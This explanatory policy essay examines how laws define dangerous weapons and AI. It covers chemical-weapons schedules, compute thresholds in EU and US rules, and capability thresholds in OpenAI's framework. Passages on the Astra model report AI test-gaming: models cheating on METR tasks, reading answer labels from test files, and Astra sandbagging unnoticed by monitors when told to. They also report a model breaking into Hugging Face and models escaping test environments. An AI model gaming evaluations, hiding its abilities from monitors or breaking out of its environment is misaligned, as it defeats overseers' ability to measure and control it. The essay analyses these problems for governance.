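In August 2020, about ten weeks after the amendment took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on any schedule. The OPCW reported that the agent combined features of two of the new entries, one of which covers only one molecule. That April, Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that such a narrow entry would let weapon makers develop close relatives of the molecule. They had also asked for another Novichok family to be added, and the OPCW's description of the poison seems to fit that family. Kelle concludes that no list will be complete.

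The general purpose criterion covered the new agent, but that did not lead to a finding against Russia. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally put four questions to the Russian government, which replied with a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address the questions. The treaty allows any member to demand a challenge inspection, but Kelle doubts that one could have produced more than circumstantial evidence and thinks it would have deepened the split among members.

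Navalny survived and returned to Russia, where he died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia poisoned Alexei Navalny with lethal frog toxin, European nations say* (2026). This poison occurs naturally in the skin of South American dart frogs, but European scientists suspect that a laboratory made the epibatidine found in the samples. The treaty's definition covers the poison either way. The five governments reported Russia to the OPCW. Russian authorities say that Navalny died of natural causes.

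The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения* (in Russian) reports that Russia's envoy to the OPCW also argued that the organisation could not discuss the case because toxins belong under the Biological Weapons Convention. This argument is weak because that treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention can both apply to the same poison. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any chemical that harms through its action on life processes, and its Schedule 1 lists two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin.

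But the envoy's choice of treaty would have practical consequences. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has much the same purpose test, but it has no inspectors and no list of agents that states must declare. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. Lists might not have exposed that programme, since the chemical schedules did not expose the Novichoks.

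Purpose is hardest to prove while the work still looks like research. In 2014 scientists at a Russian state institute published a study of epibatidine as a possible painkiller. The Insider's *The study had nothing to do with treatment* reports that only a few lines concern pain relief and that most of the paper covers the poison's toxic effects and ways to detect it in blood. A doctor who had treated Navalny in 2020 told the outlet that this cast doubt on the study's medical purpose. Yet medical research is a permitted purpose, and learning to detect a poison can be a protective one. An inspector visiting in 2014 would probably have found a small amount of an unlisted chemical and a plausible reason for having it. The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny* reports that Britain has since imposed sanctions on two Russian research staff over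 the toxin. Britain did not need a ruling from the OPCW to do this.

The general purpose criterion is also difficult for the officials who apply the treaty day to day. Kelle points out that a chemist can compare a molecule with the schedules fairly easily, but many of these officials are not chemists, and a molecule's structure doesn't show what anyone intends to do with it. Officials therefore prefer lists, and may come to treat unlisted chemicals as permitted. He urged member states to reaffirm at their 2023 review conference that the criterion applies beyond wars between states, but the conference ended without agreement on a final document.

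## How well do AI rules keyed to training compute hold up?

Legislators wanted a test for AI that was as easy to check as a list of scheduled chemicals, and most of them chose training compute. Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, so these rules hold up only as long as the relationship between compute and ability stays the same as when the rules were written.

### The rules in December 2026

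| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | about 10²³, as a guide | technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | over 10²⁵, as a presumption | notification, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security | applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
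| California, SB 53 | over 10²⁶, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | published safety framework, reports on new models and serious incidents | in force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | over 10²⁶, and over $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | signed December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
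| US Executive Order 14110 | over 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | reports to the Department of Commerce, including safety test results | issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |

The American figures come from President Biden's 2023 order. When he issued it, no developer was known to have used 10²⁶ operations to train a model, so the general line applied only to future models. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, but California and New York kept its number, and Illinois legislators have taken up a similar measure, SB 315. The order also set a lower line for biological models, because a model of DNA or proteins could be worrying at a far smaller scale than a chatbot.

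The EU's training-compute threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of the American one, and its penalties are much larger. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

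The 10²³ figure comes from guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, which don't bind the courts. It applies to models that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as typical of a model with one billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A model above the threshold can still fall outside the category if it lacks generality, and some models below it can qualify. The draft released for consultation that spring had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so officials raised the threshold tenfold within a few months.

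### Why legislators counted operations

A developer can estimate training compute with a simple calculation. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token and each parameter, it performs about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, a standard approximation set out in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025).

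The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training would have taken about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The developer chooses both quantities before the run begins because it has to reserve the chips. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the AI Act's preamble relies on this, on the grounds that training takes so much planning that companies know in advance whether they will cross the line. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, they must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that they will. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025)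 propose that the duty should start when the developer commits the resources, before there is a model to test.

Compute also tracked ability reasonably well. Researchers had found that a language model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its parameters and training text increase. Developers acted on this finding, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for the leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. In 2023 and 2024, the models trained with the most compute were mostly the most able ones.

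Legislators also wanted something outsiders could check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Officials can detect large training runs because they need buildings full of chips that draw a lot of power. Governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted.

In practice nobody independently checks the compute count. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States under the 2023 order and Britain all relied on companies' own reports. Cloud companies already keep billing records of who used which chips and for how long. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only in tests where nobody was trying to disguise the work. Electricity use can show that a large computation took place, but not whether it was AI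 training or a climate simulation. An auditor is in a better position than an inspector looking for an edited deletion in barley because the evidence exists, though regulators do not yet collect it routinely.

### The same ability for less computation

Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation, such as filtering the training text better, designing models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and tuning the training procedure. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability therefore falls every year, while the threshold in the statute stays the same.

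Estimates vary widely on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite work that puts the reduction at a factor of two to six a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from three to 60. The table shows what different rates would mean for an ability that initially needed 10²⁵ operations, including a rate of 16 from the middle of Barnett's range.

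| Yearly improvement | Compute needed two years later | Time until 10²³ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²² | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1.1 years |

If the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that at first only the largest companies could train would need no more compute than the EU's threshold for general-purpose models after about four years. If it falls 16-fold each year, this would take 20 months, which is less time than the EU spends on most legislation.

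The estimates differ partly because researchers use different tests to judge whether two models are equally able. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and a high figure strengthens his warning that compute limits will stop working. But his conclusion holds even if the compute needed for a given ability only halves each year. The threshold was set at the amount of compute the original ability required, so a model with that ability would fall below it almost at once.

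Scotts escaped USDA's plant-pest rule completely by changing the tool it used. AI developers have not replaced computation in training, so compute rules are still based on something that matters. But each operation produces more capability every year.

### Ability that the count leaves out

Some of a model's ability now comes from inference, the computation done when the model runs after training. A "reasoning" model may write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or produce many answers and choose among them. Suppose a model solves a type of problem on 20 per cent of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Ten attempts use ten times as much inference compute as one, but the model's training compute stays the same.

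Game-playing programs showed the effect earlier. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues recount that, with the same training, it played much better when it could search through possible moves than when it relied on its trained network alone.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that neither the EU rule nor the 2023 American order imposes any duty based on the computation used to run a model. In his hypothetical example, an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if it uses far more computation on each answer. Replacing training computation with computation at run time works better for some tasks than others, since producing ten answers helps little if nobody can tell which one is right.

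In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model benefits from the large model's training, so it ends up better than its own training compute would suggest. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, including text written by another model, but generating text takes far less computation than training the model that wrote it. The Commission's guidelines partly address this, since a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from did, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with distillation more directly, covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

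Light further training, or fine-tuning, has a similar effect. A developer trains a finished model a little more on a narrow task, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, so a company could add 9 × 10²⁴, nearly three times what DeepSeek used for all of V3, and still not count as a provider. The Commission set the bar high to spare the thousands of firms that adapt models for ordinary uses, and for them it makes sense. But the amount of extra compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed, and one of six studies the Commission published in October 2025 proposes looking at changes in the model's behaviour instead.

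California adds the computation from fine-tuning and other later training to the original total. This accounts for models that a company improves in stages, though the later stages often use so little computation that they add little to the total.

By 2025, training compute no longer reliably showed which of a company's models was more capable, and GPT-5 is the clearest example. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that the newer and generally stronger model had probably taken less compute to train. OpenAI had started from a smaller base model and put more effort into the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. Epoch relied on estimates because OpenAI doesn't publish the figures, and it expected training compute to resume growing with the next generation. GPT-5 probably still exceeded the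 EU's threshold, so it would still have come to regulators' attention.

### More ordinary models over the line

While some capable models fall below the threshold, a growing number of unremarkable ones exceed it, because chips are getting cheaper and companies are buying more of them. In December 2024 the European Commission said that its threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then making. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained at the scale of GPT-4, with more than 10²⁵ operations. In April 2026 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi expected tens more within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

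As training compute has grown, the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations has fallen further behind the largest runs. Epoch estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the largest runs had kept quadrupling every year from 2023, they would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷ three years later, some 130 times the threshold. Actual growth was less smooth, as GPT-5 shows.

Whether the rule is over-inclusive when it covers such a model depends on its purpose, as Bennett Moses would expect. If the purpose is to watch the few most advanced models in the world, the rule should not cover a model trained with one per cent of the leader's compute. If the purpose is to watch any model that could do serious harm, the answer is less obvious, because a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2026 is much better than one trained with the same number in 2023. If efficiency triples each year, matching the 2026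 model in 2023 would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. The model is now ordinary among its rivals, but not when compared with whatever worried the legislators.

### Is a crude first filter good enough?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called compute thresholds shortsighted and predicted that they would probably fail to reduce risk. She argues mainly that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and that regulators overestimate their ability to predict what a model of a given size will be able to do. As Ansari summarises her position, a model with more training compute may even be less risky than one with less. Hooker would replace fixed numbers with thresholds that are updated as the field changes, and combine compute with other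 measures in an index of risk.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection when he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He warned that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take safety precautions and exposed them to lawsuits by the state. Newsom evidently found a crude definition easier to accept in a law that demanded less of companies.

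Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler offer a similar defence in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and say that regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what precautions a company must take. They want regulators to use it as an initial filter to pick out models for notification and testing, then base further decisions on the test results. They think compute suits that job better than any other available measure because it correlates with ability and risk, can be counted, can be known early and can be verified by outsiders.

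Hooker and her opponents both think the compute threshold is a rough guide that needs regular revision. They disagree about whether it does more good than harm in the meantime.

The filter argument works much better for false alarms than for misses, because further scrutiny can correct only the false alarms. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a threshold covers 30 models, including eight of the dangerous ones. The other 22 go through some paperwork and testing that finds little, which is a modest burden. But nobody tests the two dangerous models below the threshold. Better algorithms, distillation and heavier use of inference all increase the number of misses. Heim and Koessler's case was strong in 2024, when the most capable models were also the largest, but it weakens each year that regulators leave the threshold unchanged.

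Hooker's critique also has a gap, because a regulator who drops the threshold still needs a way to decide before release which of the thousands of new models to examine. An index that includes measured abilities comes too late for a model still in training, so even critics tend to keep compute in their proposals.

### Europe's ways of correcting the number

The AI Act's drafters expected both kinds of error and provided a remedy for each.

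The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what it should consider, including the size and quality of the training data, results on tests of ability and the number of business users in the EU. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. This power could in theory cover every model that the threshold misses, because a model with the right abilities qualifies at any size. But the Commission has to notice the model first, and a company with no duty to notify it has little reason to draw attention to itself.

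The Commission appointed the scientists in June 2026, and they first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They had already contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information about incidents in which models had broken out of their test environments. Those requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which any threshold would cover. The meeting's agenda included cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, but listed no work on the compute threshold.

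If the threshold catches a model needlessly, the company can contest the label. It sends its arguments with its notification, and they must show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the company. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold, so a company that stops complying while it waits is taking a risk. The word "exceptionally" suggests that the drafters expected few such cases. With tens of models crossing the threshold, most of them far behind the leading ones, the exception could become the normal route, and officials would have to judge each model's abilities individually, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

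The remaining remedy is to change the compute threshold, which Article 51 requires the Commission to do when necessary. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without a new law, but Parliament or the Council can normally block the act within three months.

Officials had not used this power by July 2026, when the European Commission's consolidated text still gave the number as 10²⁵. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany had pressed a year earlier for a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has no such commercial interest and often warns about dangerous AI, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital law.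 In April 2026 it still hadn't committed itself. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the law amending the AI Act that summer kept the original timetable for the duties on the largest models.

Workload may be part of the reason for the delay, but there are also reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so Barnett concludes that the threshold should fall in any regime meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach. But hardware is also getting cheaper, and a higher threshold would allow for the fact that more companies can afford a given amount of computation. Article 51 mentions both developments in the same sentence.

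Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations and reviewing it regularly. The higher number fits the Act, which is concerned with abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models and says that the threshold should "reflect the state of the art". But a purely relative standard has the odd result that a model can be presumed harmless just because others are better. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained in 2026 just under the new threshold would match one that needed about 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 2023, more than a hundred times what GPT-4 took.

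A developer's biological or hacking tools don't become safer when a rival releases something stronger. An absolute threshold therefore suits a regulator who wants to track known dangers as they spread, while a relative one suits a regulator who wants early warning of new abilities. One number can't serve both purposes, so the EU could set two. It already has two thresholds, but the lower one requires only documentation and doesn't oblige developers to look for dangers.

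American officials have less power to adjust their rules. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the definitions in SB 53 still fit the technology, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The state's 2002 cloning law gave its health department more power.

### Adding a test of revenue

California and New York combine a compute threshold with a test of the developer's revenue. In California, any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations has some duties, but only a company that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates, has to publish a safety framework and follow it. Legislators wanted to spare universities and small firms, though few of them would reach the compute threshold as long as large training runs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The revenue test reduces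 over-inclusion, and it matters more as chips get cheaper and smaller organisations cross 10²⁶.

A revenue test does not help the rules cover capable models trained with less computation, because a company must meet the compute threshold as well. It can also miss some of the companies most worth watching. A start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a leading model before it has sold anything, and its team may have little experience with safety testing.

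The first version of New York's law instead covered models whose training computation cost more than $100 million. Spending reflects what a developer is doing more closely than revenue does, and a spending limit also covers a well-funded start-up with little revenue. But what a cost limit covers also changes over time. As chips improve, the same 10²⁶ operations cost less, so a run of that size would eventually have fallen outside the law even though its wording stayed the same. The version that takes effect in 2027 replaced the cost limit with California's revenue figure.

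### Counting the computation that runs a model

If more ability comes from inference, a legislature could count the compute used for inference too. Ansari's second paper examines twenty ways to govern AI systems while they run, such as checking customers' identities, logging requests and limiting how much a customer can use. He finds that fifteen already exist as commercial products in some form. They work when the company cooperates and the user is an ordinary one, but he rates none of them adequate against a government that runs the model itself.

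A limit on total use would also pick out the wrong activity. A model the size of DeepSeek's V3 needs about 74 billion operations for each token it writes. At that rate, a popular chatbot that gives a billion answers a day, each 500 tokens long, uses about 3.7 × 10²² operations daily. One automated research project that runs to 100 million tokens uses about 7.4 × 10¹⁸, a five-thousandth as much. The limit would flag the chatbot and miss the project, although the project's long reasoning might produce something a single pass could not. The limit would have to apply to each task or each customer, and somebody would have to decide when a series of requests amounts to one task.

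That requires watching individual users, which raises privacy problems. A regulator can learn the size of a training run without seeing anything private, but it can't tell what a million-token request was for without reading it. Identity checks on cloud customers, which Ansari discusses as a model, were designed for a few large clients renting thousands of chips for months, but inference arrives as millions of small requests, many generated by other software.

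Running a model is also harder to regulate than training one. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone with those few chips can run it for as long as they like, and no provider tracks their use.

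## Can a law define dangerous AI by what it can do?

Legislators count training operations because they worry about what a model can do, but a law could address that directly. It could ban a use or an output, such as a fake nude photograph of a real person. It could also apply to any model with a certain ability, such as breaking into well-protected computers, before anyone has misused it. Bans on uses and outputs are much easier to write than rules based on abilities.

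### Bans on uses and outputs

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. They include social scoring and manipulating or exploiting people, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). *EU Releases Draft Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under AI Act*, a summary by the audit firm BABL AI, also lists the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras.

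A further ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that make intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Legislators added it that summer, after the Grok chatbot on X briefly let people generate sexualised images of real women.

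These bans don't depend on how a developer trained the model, because the harm comes from the picture or the practice. A court judging a fake nude needs to know whom it shows, whether that person consented and which system made it. If a new kind of image generator replaces today's, the ban still applies without changes.

The drafters still had to decide when a company is responsible for what its system produces. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider breaks the ban if either the system is intended to produce such material, or the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system as it stands and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

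An app for trying on clothes has a lawful purpose, but if it undresses anyone in a photograph when a user types the right phrase, the company selling it needs safeguards that reliably stop this. The company is probably safe if users can defeat its filters only by retraining the model, because the European ban excludes results that need "significant technical modification". A provider can't escape the ban by pleading good intentions, whereas the blinding-laser protocol depends only on what the designers meant to build. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the ban therefore covers general-purpose systems as well as purpose-built "nudifier" apps.

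A business that uses somebody else's system breaks the ban only if it does so to make such material. The Act's definition of such users leaves out people acting privately, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is a matter for national law.

The requirement for "adequate" safeguards is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and companies had to comply with it before officials had finished explaining what it meant. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

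Enforcement began badly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators. The definition did not cause these problems, since nobody disputes that it covers undressing websites.

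A ban on certain AI outputs mostly takes effect after someone has produced one. That is tolerable when each misuse injures a few people at most and the authorities can stop the next. It is a poor way to deal with a model that could help someone release a pathogen, so some people want the law to cover what a model can do.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The most complete capability definitions so far come from AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model could contribute to "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model at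 the Critical level creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological one without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
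| AI self-improvement | equals giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | is a superhuman research scientist, or yields a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

None of these definitions mentions a training method or an amount of computation, so better algorithms don't make them obsolete. Several also measure against a fixed year. A model that gives novices the same help in 2030 as in 2025 still counts, however ordinary it has become, which is not true of a test that compares a model with the current leaders. (OpenAI does reserve the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, provided that it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.)

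But much depends on words such as "meaningful", "reasonably hardened" and "many". A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High cybersecurity threshold was "pretty vague" and the Critical one sounded "extremely high".

OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks that it sets beforehand, called indicative thresholds, and can follow them with closer study by experts. It then uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, rather than a test score alone, to decide whether a model has reached a capability level.

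### How OpenAI classified Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach that level. This was about sixteen months after OpenAI published the threshold that the critic thought extremely high.

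The threshold involves zero-day exploits, which are pieces of code that break in through a software flaw the makers don't know about and so haven't fixed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI thought this score overstated Astra's ability, because the model may have seen old flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two zero-days in the process.

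The strongest evidence came from trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary tools, then supervised it for safety without contributing ideas. After 29 hours it had broken out of a browser's protective sandbox and run its own code on the machine. The experts then realised their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took up to 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

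Irregular, an outside security laboratory, also tested Astra, which solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

It is debatable whether that amounts to exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A sceptic could say that OpenAI had shown exploits in only one browser and one operating system, and that outside testers had found less, but a cautious official could say that a model which defeats both in about 53 hours of work will defeat others. OpenAI took the cautious view, which is sensible for a company deciding how careful to be. A court applying a criminal statute would have to adopt the narrower reading, because ambiguous wording is interpreted in favour of the accused.

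Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and makes the decision. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside experts may advise, but no outsider has a vote.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only some of its work. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August and continued smaller work under stricter controls.

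OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. Because OpenAI writes the Critical standard and judges when it has been met, an outsider can't establish whether the partial pause satisfied the rule.

Astra's release began on 3 September, two days after the announcement. The general version refuses many hacking requests, and a small group of testers received the advanced abilities first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Defenders looking for flaws to repair make much the same requests as thieves looking for flaws to exploit.

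### The EU's criteria other than compute

When the Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold, it must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024:

- the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous it is, how readily it learns new tasks and which tools it can use
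- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access, and its number of registered end users

Of the annex's criteria, only the evaluations measure ability. Parameters and data are proxies with the same weakness as compute, and the number of users measures how many people a fault would affect. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, set pass marks, or mention hacking or biological weapons, so a company can't work out in advance how the Commission would rule. This uncertainty would be unacceptable in a criminal law, but it matters less here because the Commission decides case by case and its decision brings extra duties rather than punishment.

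### What the tests can establish

Hacking is the easiest dangerous ability to demonstrate, because an exploit either works or doesn't. When Astra takes control of a computer, that is close to proof that it can hack. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, since it might have succeeded with another week, a better prompt or better tools. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

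Other abilities have no such clear sign of success. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Its 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. If a law banned models that scored above 40 hours, whether this one was legal would depend on a scoring choice that legislators may not have considered.

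Refusals cause a similar problem. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, with an indicative threshold of 80 per cent. The model answered 38 correctly (63 per cent), but its score rises to 90 per cent if questions it declined or gave only a safe partial answer to count as successes. OpenAI counts them because a model trained to refuse may still know the answer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its scores.

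The pass marks are uncertain too. OpenAI set the pass marks for three of its Critical-level biology tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It calls these thresholds preliminary and says they are difficult to set. One of the tests measures how well the model predicts the effects of small changes to a harmless human protein, and OpenAI hopes this skill tracks the ability to design something dangerous. OpenAI is retiring an older test, in which some versions of the model had inferred the number of right answers from a label in the test files containing "single_true".

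A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, worked with OpenAI on this problem in 2025. In one experimental training run, the rate at which the model showed signs of recognising a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily cheat on it, but when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing. A law that restricts capable models gives developers a reason to want low scores, and a regulator would need a way to tell a weak model from one that is deliberately underperforming.

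The most direct way to test whether AI helps novices in biology is to watch them attempt laboratory work with and without it. A randomised trial published in 2026 compared novices who could use AI models from mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet, 153 people in all. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the central series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, which is four people and five if the groups were nearly equal in size. The trial found no evidence that the models helped people finish, but it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people in the AI group would have finished on average, compared with five in the other, and a difference that size could still be due to chance.

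The trial measured something close to OpenAI's High threshold for biology. Astra, a much later model, has nevertheless exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of the four written tests that OpenAI uses for that level. The company treats it as High as a precaution, but says laboratory studies may change this conclusion. Precaution is a good reason to add safeguards to a product, but it would be a strange basis for a conviction.

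Testing also covers only one version of a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites work in which researchers removed the safety training from a published model with 70 billion parameters, using less than $200 of computing. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can retrain it, combine it with other models and give it new tools, and nobody has to test the results.

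### Outside evaluators, safety cases and two-stage tests

One response is to take the judgement away from the developer. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that publishes its criteria and certifies models against them. They also consider leaving the judgement with companies, which is fast but unverified, and writing thresholds into statute, which is authoritative but slow and coarse. An independent body would remove the conflict of interest in the Astra decision and could impose one rule for scoring refusals and cheating. It would not by itself make the biology tests more informative, since the outside evaluators have much the same tests.

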